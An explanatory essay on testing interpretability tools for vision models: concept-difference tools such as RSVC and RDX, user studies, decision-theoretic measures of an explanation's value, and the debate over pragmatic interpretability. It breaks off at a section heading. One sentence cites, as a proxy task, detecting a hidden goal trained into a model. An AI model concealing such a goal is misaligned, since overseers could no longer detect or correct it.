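# Testing interpretability tools for vision models with user studies and in real use

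## What vision interpretability tools show and how they are usually judged

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input, for example to name what is in a photograph or to turn the photograph into numbers that other software can search and compare. It learns from a large collection of images, not from rules written by a programmer, so its code does not show what in an image it responds to. Interpretability tools are methods and programs meant to show people what the model responds to or why it gave a particular output. Researchers have put far more work into building these tools than into testing whether they help anyone.

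Suppose an engineer maintains a product that uses vision model A to name the animals in users' photographs. A newer model B has about the same accuracy on the engineer's test images, and the engineer must decide whether to switch. Similar accuracy isn't enough to decide, because equally accurate models can fail on different photographs. So the engineer runs a tool that compares the two models and returns a long list of concept differences, which are visual patterns that one model represents and the other represents poorly or not at all. Each entry in this difference list is a grid of example images.

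Pairs of models that have similar accuracy but represent different concepts are easy to find. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which score 79.8% and 81.3% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The paper's tool, RSVC, found a pattern for hands lifting a barbell that ResNet-50 represents and ViT-S apparently does not. RSVC extracts ten concepts per class, so a comparison on all of ImageNet starts from 10,000 concepts for each model. The same researchers' later tool, RDX, described in *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), found differences between two models that score 91.8% and 92.1% on photographs of primates. A list of such differences does not show whether any of them should affect an engineer's choice between the models.

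### Embeddings and heatmaps

A vision model represents an image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and many models produce several embeddings per image. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a widely used model that learned from unlabelled images. It divides an image into small squares and produces 261 embeddings, most of them for a single square. Each embedding has 768 numbers. Two photographs of gibbons will usually have embeddings that are closer to each other than to the embedding of a photograph of a mitten. The usual view is that a single number in an embedding means little because it rises and falls with several unrelated patterns.

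A heatmap is an overlay on a single image that marks the parts that most affected the model's output, without involving the embedding. For a photograph of a duck on a pond, model A's heatmap may highlight mostly the water and very little of the bird, which hints that the model uses water as a cue for ducks.

A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not which property of that part. If the water is highlighted, the reason could be its colour, the ripples or the flat horizon. One participant in the user study *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) had rows of pictures with the whole animal highlighted and complained that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Some heatmaps have a worse defect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on how interpretability methods mislead, cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues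 that one popular class of heatmaps was insensitive to whether the model had been trained at all.

### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

Partly for such reasons the field has been moving from heatmaps to concepts, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, describe. A concept is a visual pattern that a tool finds in a model's embeddings. Most concept tools rest on dictionary learning. Take n images and stack their embeddings, each d numbers long, into a table A with n rows and d columns. The method then looks for two tables whose product comes close to it:

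A ≈ U W

Each row of W is the direction of one concept in the embedding space, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image. In a blue jay example from the RSVC work, one concept corresponds to the bird's tail and another to the sky behind it. The embedding of a patch showing the tail against the sky might be roughly 0.9 times the tail direction plus 0.4 times the sky direction (figures invented for illustration).

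A sparse autoencoder does the same job on a larger scale, and Dhimoila and colleagues call it the default method today. It is a small network that learns to describe each embedding using a few concepts out of thousands, and then to rebuild the embedding from those few. Training penalises any difference between the original and the rebuilt version, and the number of active concepts is limited. A square of a photograph that shows a rabbit's ear might be described by concepts such as fur, a curved outline and soft light. Fel and colleagues allowed 8 active concepts per embedding out of a dictionary of 32,000. Their version recovers a little over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's embeddings. More than a tenth therefore falls outside the dictionary and cannot appear in any grid.

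Two of their other observations matter to anyone who reads a list of differences between models. Plain sparse autoencoders produce different concepts from one training run to the next, so they used a variant that ties every concept to real embeddings. An engineer who ran an unstable tool twice could get two different lists for the same two models. They also found what they call "Elsewhere" concepts. For the class rabbit, one of the most important concepts is active all over the picture except on the rabbit, and it vanishes when the rabbit is removed. A heatmap of that concept highlights the grass, so a viewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background.

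### From a grid of images to a sentence

A direction in embedding space is a list of numbers, so the tool uses images to show what it represents. It scores every image in a collection by how strongly the concept is present, sorts them, and shows the highest-scoring ones in a grid, typically of 9 to 25 images. In everyday use, people call this grid "the concept", though it is only a sample from the high end of the scale.

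The images that activate a concept most strongly can be a poor guide to how it responds to other images. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of a concept for roundness in a collection of shapes that run from squares to circles. The concept reacts to every rounded shape, but most strongly to circles, so the grid of top images contains circles and the viewer writes down "circles". The problem is worse when comparing two models, because a concept may have the same top images in both but respond quite differently to lower-ranked images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to deliberately build a network in which a unit's top images do not correspond to what it usually responds to.

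Someone then has to describe the grid in words. An engineer can do little with 25 pictures of monkeys, but can act on a sentence such as "model A mixes up species when there is a fence in front of them". It takes work to reach such a hypothesis, a statement about when a model fails or how two models differ. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reproduces a trial from an earlier experiment in which a viewer can easily tell that a unit does not detect corn, by comparison with images that leave it inactive, but what the unit does respond to is "hard to articulate". Kondapaneni and colleagues found labelling grids "time consuming and cognitively demanding" and tried giving the job to ChatGPT-4o, whose descriptions they judged clear and helpful. A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 units, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes, and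 it is now common to ask a language model to name them. This saves labour but adds a step at which the description can go wrong.

Even an accurate description of the grid may reveal nothing about what the model does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that images can look coherent together even when the concept has not been shown to influence the model's output. It suggests testing this by intervention, which means changing the concept inside the model and checking whether the output changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats what a sparse autoencoder produces as hypotheses that still need testing.

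### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed a classification that researchers still use. It sorts evaluations by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula to compute a proxy score for the quality of an explanation. For a difference list, this score might be how often two images from the same grid lie closer together in model A than in model B. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level fits best when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. They also allow it for immature methods and where an experiment on people would be unethical.

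In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They can be members of the public, which makes the experiment cheaper and the pool of participants larger. A participant might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. For example, someone with no stake in the engineer's decision could look at a grid from model B and predict which of two new photographs will score higher on that concept. Success would show that the grid conveys something about the model, but not that seeing it helps the engineer make a better choice.

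Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with real users doing real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention doctors making diagnoses, and a system of homework hints that researchers judged by how well students did on a later test. Here, engineers could choose between models A and B, some with the difference list and some without, to see whose choices turn out better. The paper also recommends a comparison with explanations that people produce. For the engineers, this could be half a page from a colleague who has spent an afternoon with both models. That may be a hard standard for a list of several hundred grids to meet.

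The value of a proxy score depends on whether it predicts how well people do, and the value of a simplified task depends on whether it predicts results on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both questions as open problems.

### How rarely people take part

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many explainable AI papers had tested their methods with people. Over three months, they worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers with a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a phrase like "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback" there. Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had tested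 their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 40%, or 30% if they were being pessimistic.

The figure is very probably too low. The team did not read the other 18,001 papers, and the second search omitted "user study" and "participants", two of the most common terms for such work in abstracts. The searches also excluded workshop papers and anything not in English. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

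Other counts are higher. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did search for "user study" and "participant", and found 97 suitable papers in five years of nine leading conferences. They put the share of evaluations that involve people at about 20%, based on an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top AI conferences. A third of the papers in that review had only anecdotal evidence. One in five is probably the better estimate for papers that introduce a method at a major conference. All these counts cover explainable AI in general, so the share for vision tools could differ.

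Some studies with people also provide little evidence. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many in effect asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the output explainable.

Papers without user studies mostly report the algorithm's performance, sometimes with a few examples of its output. Judging a tool by looking at selected examples, with no measured task, is called qualitative inspection, and it is weak evidence even when everyone is honest. One problem is that someone has to choose the examples. For one RSVC figure, Kondapaneni and colleagues narrowed the concepts down by two numerical criteria and then picked those that were "easiest to interpret". They state this openly, but readers still learn little about the typical grid. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations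 Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) raises the same worry about "hand-picked" images generally. When a paper doesn't disclose the selection, readers may be unable to detect it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which studied a different type of explanation, found that cherry-picking can look just like ordinary variation. Another problem is hindsight. An engineer who already knows that model B does better on birds will find a reason for it in the bird grids, and could have found one just as easily if model A had done better. Participants in *HIVE* (2021) showed a related tendency: when given an explanation, they leaned towards believing the model's prediction, even when it was wrong. Usually, no grid could have counted against the tool anyway, because even a muddled one can be explained as a concept too abstract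 to name. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, much as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had urged. The engineer could, for example, write down before looking at any errors that A will do worse than B on animals behind fences, and then count the mistakes on a few hundred such photographs.

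## Theory: what it means for an explanation to improve a decision

Suppose the engineer correctly predicts that model A makes more mistakes than model B on animals behind fences. Knowing this may still be useless if the product's users rarely photograph animals behind fences, or if the engineer was going to switch to B anyway.

### Decisions that change because of an insight

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability work by what people do with it. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An insight is any output of the work, such as a finding about how a model represents images. An action is a decision that someone makes in response to the insight and would not have made without it. By this definition, a difference list that only confirms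 what the engineer already planned to do has led to no action, even if its grids are accurate.

Orgad and colleagues rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability research. A remark that difference lists may help engineers choose models scores low on both. The advice "Keep A for the wildlife-park customers until B has had more training on fenced enclosures" is concrete but untested. It would score high on validation only after someone had followed it and counted the errors. One of the examples they place high on both scales is work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players could learn.

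The definition has a gap because a decision can meet it by changing without improving. An engineer who would have kept A might look through 300 tidy grids, feel reassured and switch to a faulty B, and that would still count as an action. Orgad and colleagues write that actions should ideally lead to improvements, and the validation scale is meant to catch harmful ones, but this leaves open how to measure the improvement and how large it could have been.

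Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They want the comparison to include whatever a practitioner would do without interpretability. For language models, that means rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. Both often beat interpretability methods at steering a model on AxBench, a benchmark they cite. For two vision models, the obvious equivalent is a table of error rates by class and a folder of the photographs on which the models disagree. If a difference list helps engineers no more than that folder does, they have little reason to run the tool.

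### The most that any explanation could add

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that such proposals leave "concrete task" vague. To define a task, a researcher has to state the possible states of the world, the choices available to the person, what the person sees before choosing, and the score for each choice in each state. The researcher also needs the probabilities that relate what the person sees to the true state.

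The engineer can either replace A with B or keep A, and B may have a hidden fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing A gains 10 if B is sound and loses 40 if B is faulty, that keeping A gives 0, and that the probability of a fault is 0.3. With no further information, replacing A gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so the engineer should keep A. An engineer who knew whether B was faulty would replace A only when B was sound, and would gain 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. No tool can therefore be worth more than 7 to an engineer who would otherwise keep A.

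Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build their method of evaluating explanations on this kind of calculation. A signal V is anything a person sees before deciding. Its benchmark is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E_s [ u(a, s) | v ] ]

where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the true state is s. To compute it, take each thing v that the signal might show, work out how likely each state is given v, and pick the action with the best average payoff. Then average those payoffs over everything the signal might show, weighted by how often it comes up. An ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities gets R(V), and nobody with only the same signal can do better on average. Without a signal, the ideal decision-maker gets R(∅), the payoff of the single best action, which is 0 in the example.

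Now let X stand for everything there is to see about a case, here the two models and how they respond to any photograph. Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value of explanation as

R(X) − R(∅)

This is 7 if a complete examination of both models would settle whether B is faulty, and less if some doubt would remain. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula because a tool computes it from information already in X, and an ideal decision-maker could have done the same computation. So if Z is the explanation, R(X, Z) = R(X). Guo and colleagues prove this for explanations computed from a model's input and prediction, using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal derived from another is never worth more than the original. The result also applies to a difference list as long as X includes the embeddings that the tool compares.

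Anyone who offers an explanation assumes that its users don't make ideal use of the information available to them, which is a safe assumption. A difference list saves the engineer time by providing information they could in principle get by running both models on every photograph in the archive and studying the results for a year. Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which people fall short of the ideal. Some misread the evidence, and an explanation can help them if it is easier to read than the raw data. Others form the right beliefs but still make bad decisions.

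The upper limit depends only on the task, so researchers can calculate it before they test any tool. Suppose only 2% of new models had the fault. The engineer should then replace A without looking at anything, which gives an average of 9. Perfect information would raise this to 9.8, so even a flawless tool could add only 0.8 for an engineer who already chose well. A trial on such models would probably show little benefit, however good the tool was.

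### What one list adds

If the fault rate is again 30%, an engineer might have a difference list that flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. Reducing a long list to a single flag is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy. Out of 100 new models, 30 are faulty, and the list flags 24 of them and misses 6. Of the 70 sound models, it flags 14 and clears 56. An engineer who switches only to unflagged models gains 56 × 10 − 6 × 40 = 320 over the 100 decisions, or 3.2 per decision. Switching to flagged models would lose money, since 24 of the 38 are faulty.

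The list's own contribution, R(Z) − R(∅), is therefore 3.2 out of a possible 7. The other 3.8 is information about the models that the list does not contain. A user might still get some of that information if the grids led them to the right photographs, so Guo and colleagues warn that ranking explanations by their own contribution may not predict which works best in practice.

The 3.2 figure also depends on the payoffs. If the loss from a fault were 5 instead of 40, switching to a flagged model would still bring a gain on average, because the gains (14 × 10) would exceed the losses (24 × 5). An ideal engineer would then replace A every time and ignore the flags, so the same list would be worth nothing. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every level of risk at which a person might change their mind. In the original example, that level is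 a 20% chance of a fault. An explanation that does better than another at every level is more informative for any decision about the same two possibilities.

Even an informative list may contain only what engineers already know. Guo and colleagues therefore record what people decide without the explanation and treat those decisions, H, as a signal. The remaining possible gain is R(X) − R(H), of which the explanation directly supplies R(H, Z) − R(H). Suppose the engineer's team already follows a check that produces exactly the same flags as the list. R(H) is then 3.2 and the remaining possible gain is 3.8, but the list supplies none of it. If the check instead had the same error rates as the list but made its mistakes independently, an engineer who switched only when both were clear would average 4.0, so the list would add 0.8.

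*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI advice in general: a system can become more accurate without becoming more helpful if it improves on things its user already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found some evidence for this in an online experiment, where people improved more when the AI model had more information that they lacked.

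### What people do with it

Everything so far assumes that people use the list perfectly. The behavioural value of an explanation is the average payoff of real people who have it minus that of real people who have the same other information but not the explanation. Randomised trials measure this difference. It can range from a large gain to a large loss, as the invented figures show for engineers who keep A unless persuaded otherwise.

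| What engineers do with the list | Average payoff | Payoff without the list | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it every time | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Follow it half the time, otherwise keep A | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Feel reassured by it and always replace A | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Follow it, but already had a check with the same flags | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The list is equally accurate in every row, so an automatic score computed from the list alone would be the same for a team that gains 3.2 per decision and a team that loses 5.

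A behavioural value can exceed the theoretical maximum. If engineers without the list always replaced A, they would average −5, and following the list faithfully would improve their results by 8.2. Guo and colleagues say such a result suggests a badly designed task, since telling participants that 30% of new models are faulty could have improved their results by 5 without any tool. Hullman says researchers commonly make a related mistake in user studies, giving participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grading them by another. For example, a participant who assumes that the penalty for a fault is 5 and ignores every flag has chosen sensibly, but looks careless to a researcher who has set the penalty at 40.

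Guo and colleagues tested their method on the decision whether to order a biopsy after a chest X-ray. Using the images and patient records could improve on the best single choice for all patients by about a quarter. Each of four kinds of explanation offered much less improvement on its own, and almost none beyond the doctors' decisions, which the team had inferred from written radiology reports.

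Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments on text. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly unaided. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting is a placebo explanation, meaning output that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed. The effects on accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Guo and colleagues note that their calculation would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study, but they made it afterwards and reanalysed only two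 experiments.

Their remaining test is the closest to a difference list. The task was to tell whether a language model had learned from toxic comments, given its most important sparse autoencoder concepts. The first three concepts contained nearly all the useful information, but accuracy kept rising as more were added, from no gain with one or two concepts to a gain of 4 points with five. It stayed far below what the concepts would have allowed. A language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of a person, so the result shows how to run the calculation but not how well people would do the task.

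The method is harder to apply to a choice between vision models than the example suggests, because the benchmark needs many cases in which someone knows the truth. When the decision is which model to use, each case is a pair of models. The engineer has only one pair and doesn't know whether B is faulty, so the 80% and 20% in the example could come only from running the tool on many other pairs with known faults. Images add another difficulty. Each one is unique, so a naive calculation could memorise the right answer for every image. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases together first.

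### Is usefulness the right standard?

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want researchers to check their progress on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal they can't yet test. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They leave room for free exploration, but after about two weeks of it, researchers should try to show that what they have found makes something possible.

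Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild a language model's internal representations from a few concepts, but could not work out what a better score meant in practice. It learned more by testing them on a practical task. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few such concepts would do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, but they recommend building a dataset instead when the question is already clear. An engineer who already suspects fences would therefore collect photographs of fences. A difference list is most likely to be useful when it reveals a fault that nobody suspected.

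David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, answered them that month at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who in 1600 were making spectacles from fine glass. In 1609 Galileo used their glass to increase the magnification of the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the instrument at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that nobody could have named this use of the glass in advance.

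The story also supports the other side. Galileo's telescope had already passed a practical test, because the senators could check what they saw by waiting a few hours for the ships to arrive. A reader also objected that Galileo hoped to settle a live argument about the heavens and wasn't just stargazing. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and revised the text. One success picked in hindsight also doesn't show how many equally curious people found nothing.

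Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of full understanding on more practical grounds. Gao argues that fixing a model without understanding it is like changing a program's settings until it happens to work, with no warning of when it will break again. Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress without outside tasks, by replacing part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and checking whether the network still performs. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind.

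*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models and rewarding them for how well people perform using their answers. The training target would then be something like behavioural value. The post suggests that another language model could replace the people, but this would have the same weakness as the toxic-comment test.

Past research gives some support to the view that understanding models is useful in practice. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which interpretability work led to better models, two of them in vision. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for looking inside networks to find an image classifier that outperformed the best one at the time. More recently, researchers improved vision transformers, a common type of vision model, by adding "register tokens", extra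 inputs that hold no part of the image. In both cases, researchers used what they had learned to build a better model, which is different from an engineer making a better choice between two finished ones.

The advocates of practical tests concede a good deal. Orgad and colleagues write that they do not disagree with Bau, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries and want some researchers to keep doing it, but they think there is too much of it because researchers enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a worry that these concessions don't fully answer. If interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods that don't use the model's internals, the work that survives will be the work that passes this test, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

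In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers keep producing methods without having settled what an explanation is for or how to recognize a good one. They used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined any goal of explanation, and 11% included a user study. The user-study figure is well below the one in five from the earlier review of conference papers, but it is rough, since the team disagreed with about one in eight of the 25 model answers they checked by hand. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom about three quarters had found explanation methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% said they had difficulty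 knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could do very well ahead of its theory because rising accuracy on shared benchmarks gave it a clear signal of progress, and that explanation research has nothing comparable. They don't ask for a pause in developing methods. They aim their criticism mainly at methods meant to help people, and leave aside research that studies the inside of models for science.

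That distinction clears up much of the dispute. "Model A has a concept for animals behind fences and model B has none" is a claim about two networks, so it should be tested with a prediction that could fail, whether or not anyone acts on the answer. Nanda and colleagues ask for little more than this from claims of understanding, provided the subject is important. They reserve the comparison with simpler methods for claims that a technique works. Even the scientific standard is hard to meet. Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three criteria, with sparse autoencoders failing on reproducibility.

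Bau's argument is about which questions deserve years of work, and no trial could refute it before that work is done. It also does not support the claim that a particular list helps engineers now. Anyone who offers engineers a difference list to help them choose between models is claiming that the list has positive behavioural value, and has to show this by comparing the list with the error table and the folder of disagreements.

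## Evidence without users: inspection, planted differences and automatic scores

It makes sense to check that the differences on a list are real before asking whether the list helps engineers. Researchers who build comparison tools have mostly tested whether the differences are real. Their tests need no participants, so they are easy to repeat for every new version of a tool. RSVC and RDX show how much such tests can establish.

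### How RSVC finds a missing concept

RSVC analyses one class at a time. For blue jays, it takes 100 images that model A labels as blue jays, rightly or wrongly, and cuts each into 16 patches. Dictionary learning then reduces the patches' embeddings to ten concepts. RSVC does the same for model B, then pools the two sets of images and calculates how strongly each concept is present in every patch.

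Next it checks whether B's embeddings contain the information in each of A's concepts. Let u list the strength of one of A's concepts in n patches, and let E be the table of B's embeddings for the same patches. RSVC looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ (E w − u)² + λ Σ |w|

The first term is the error in predicting the concept from B's embeddings. The second penalises large weights, so the prediction relies on only a few of the numbers in each embedding. RSVC then applies the weights to new images and correlates the predicted strengths with the real ones. A similarity near 1 means that B represents the concept in some form, while one near 0 means that no simple weighted sum of B's numbers recovers it.

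Predicting A's ten concepts from B's whole embedding is slower than matching them directly with B's ten, but it avoids the false alarms that direct matching would raise. For example, A may have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while B has one for each. Neither of B's concepts would match A's well, although B holds the same information.

For a concept that B fails to predict, RSVC shows three grids: patches where the concept is strongest in A, patches where B's prediction is much too low, and patches where it is much too high. In the barbell example, the prediction from ViT-S is too low for hands, people and squat racks, and too high for weight plates. Kondapaneni and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the concept is missing, but their evidence is qualitative inspection by people who know the tool well.

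### How RDX subtracts one model from another

Extracting concepts from each model separately works badly when the models are similar. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, then compared an early version that was 94% accurate with the final one, which was 98% accurate. A standard dictionary method produced almost the same grids for both. A sparse autoencoder did worse, because its grids made the weaker version look better at separating the digits, which could have led an engineer with only those grids to choose the wrong model.

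RDX compares the models before it forms any concepts. For each image, it ranks all the other images from nearest to farthest, once by A's embeddings and once by B's. Let r_A and r_B be the two ranks of the same neighbour. RDX scores the difference as

G = tanh( γ (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B) )

The function tanh limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches the ends. If γ is 0.1, a neighbour that ranks 1st in A and 101st in B scores almost exactly −1, while one that ranks 500th in A and 600th in B scores −0.02. Plain subtraction would give −100 for both, although only the first pair is nearly identical in one model but not in the other. Dividing by the smaller rank keeps RDX from filling its grids with images that are far apart in both models.

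RDX then converts each score into a link strength between two images, using exp(−5G). The strength is about 148 for the first pair, 1.1 for the second, and would be 1 for a pair with no difference. A clustering algorithm groups images with strong links. If the user wants five grids, RDX forms six clusters and discards the one with the weakest links. From each remaining cluster, it shows nine images that are especially close together in A compared with B. Swapping the models gives the grids for B.

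The user can also align the models first, by finding the linear transformation that makes one model's embeddings as similar as possible to the other's. In a comparison on photographs of maples, a cluster of trees in autumn colours disappeared after alignment. Both models could represent it, but one gave it less prominence. The list produced after alignment is probably more relevant to an engineer training a classifier on top of the embeddings, because the classifier can make up for a linear transformation. An engineer building an image search that uses the distances directly should look at the unaligned list too, since the search can't correct for such differences.

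### What planted differences rule out

With two ordinary models, nobody knows what the right list would contain. Researchers therefore plant a difference and check whether the tool finds it.

To test RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square added. In one training set the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a kind of sea duck, so it helped to identify them. In the other it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help to identify any species. Both networks scored about 34% on the test images, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference. RSVC found a concept for the pink square in the first network, and the second network's similarity to that concept was about 0. The networks were still highly similar on two other eider concepts, one for the plumage and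 one for water in the background.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on a wider range of planted differences. In one test, both models learned from upright and upside-down digits, but only one had to give the upside-down digits new labels. RDX's grids for the other model mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s, as expected. In another test, the model described each bird photograph by 112 scores for human-defined features, and the researchers deleted the score for spotted wings. RDX showed that the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots, while the complete version grouped spotted birds together. A standard dictionary method produced indistinguishable grids for the two versions, with themes such as yellow birds and seabirds.

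These results show that the tools can detect some real differences and that RSVC, at least, doesn't report a difference in every comparison. This is stronger evidence than a figure of attractive grids.

But the people who judged the grids knew what to look for, so after deleting the spotted-wing score, they would notice spots. A stricter test would give the same grids to someone who doesn't know whether spots, yellow backs or nothing had been changed. The planted differences were also easy to name and limited to one feature or one simple change in the labels. When the RSVC team added photographs of cars to one model's training, some resulting differences were clear, such as a racing stripe, but others were too abstract to describe.

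Two versions of the same bird model, trained from different random starting points, had an average concept similarity of about 0.89, against 0.80 for models pretrained by different methods before their training on birds. So even models that an engineer would regard as interchangeable differ somewhat. RDX never returns an empty list of differences for such models, because it always forms as many clusters as the user requests.

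### A score that rewards the right distances

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared RDX with other methods automatically, using the binary success rate. For a grid of images meant to show a concept of model A, this rate is the share of image pairs that are closer together in model A than in model B. RDX beat the standard methods in all the comparisons.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, since RDX chooses images that are closer together in A than in B. The team also set γ to the value that gave the highest success rate. Even two models with random embeddings could produce a high score, because images that happened to be close in one would usually be far apart in the other. A high score shows that a grid reflects some difference in distances, but even a grid with a perfect score could mean nothing to the people looking at it. A low score is a good reason to distrust a grid.

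Kondapaneni and colleagues give an example of the problem in which they used two variants of RDX to compare a normal digit model with one that had learned to treat 3s and 5s as the same digit. Both variants scored well. One returned three grids of neatly grouped 3s for the normal model, while the other returned one such grid and two unrelated to the planted difference. They therefore advise against optimising the score directly and say that researchers should always look at the grids as well. This advice is sensible, but it makes the evaluation depend on qualitative inspection again.

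### From a difference to an error

A real difference may still have no effect on what the models output, so RSVC's replacement test checks whether it does. The test replaces the strengths of one of A's concepts with the strengths predicted from B, rebuilds A's embeddings and passes them to A's classifier. No prediction is perfect, so the test compares the result with that of the same replacement using predictions from A's own embeddings.

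For concepts that mattered to A's decisions, lower similarity went with a larger change in the classifier's output. For unimportant concepts, the replacement had almost no effect, however low the similarity. So the low scores can't all come from images on which the concept is irrelevant. The test doesn't show which model is better, because it counts changed answers whether or not they were right. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that a model can lack a concept and still do well on the class, since there are many correct ways to recognise the same thing.

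One of their side experiments suggests that a short list of dissimilar concepts offers little reassurance. They trained a bird model without any of the 169 classes of waterbirds, then retrained only its final layer on all the birds. Accuracy fell from 34% to 25%, but the number of dissimilar concepts was only slightly higher than when they retrained the original model from a different random start.

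RDX's results also show that differences between models' concepts are only loosely connected to differences in accuracy. On four species of maple, a version of CLIP trained further on nature photographs scored 79.6%, against 75.2% for the original. RDX found five groups of images that only the retrained model kept together. Both models classified the images in two of these groups reasonably well, so the difference hardly mattered for that task. For two others, the retrained model got 7 and 8 of the nine images right, compared with 5 and 4 for the original. With only nine images per grid, these gaps are weak evidence. On crows and ravens, the two models were almost equally accurate (78.7% and 79.0%), but RDX found differences, including a concept for footprints that only the original CLIP had. That could matter for an app that identifies animal tracks, but not for one that names birds in flight.

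The RDX team lists as a limitation that only some of the method's grids line up with differences in classification, and says that linking the two needs more work. The team next plans to test RDX in real applications with experts such as radiologists or ecologists.

### Twenty thousand grids

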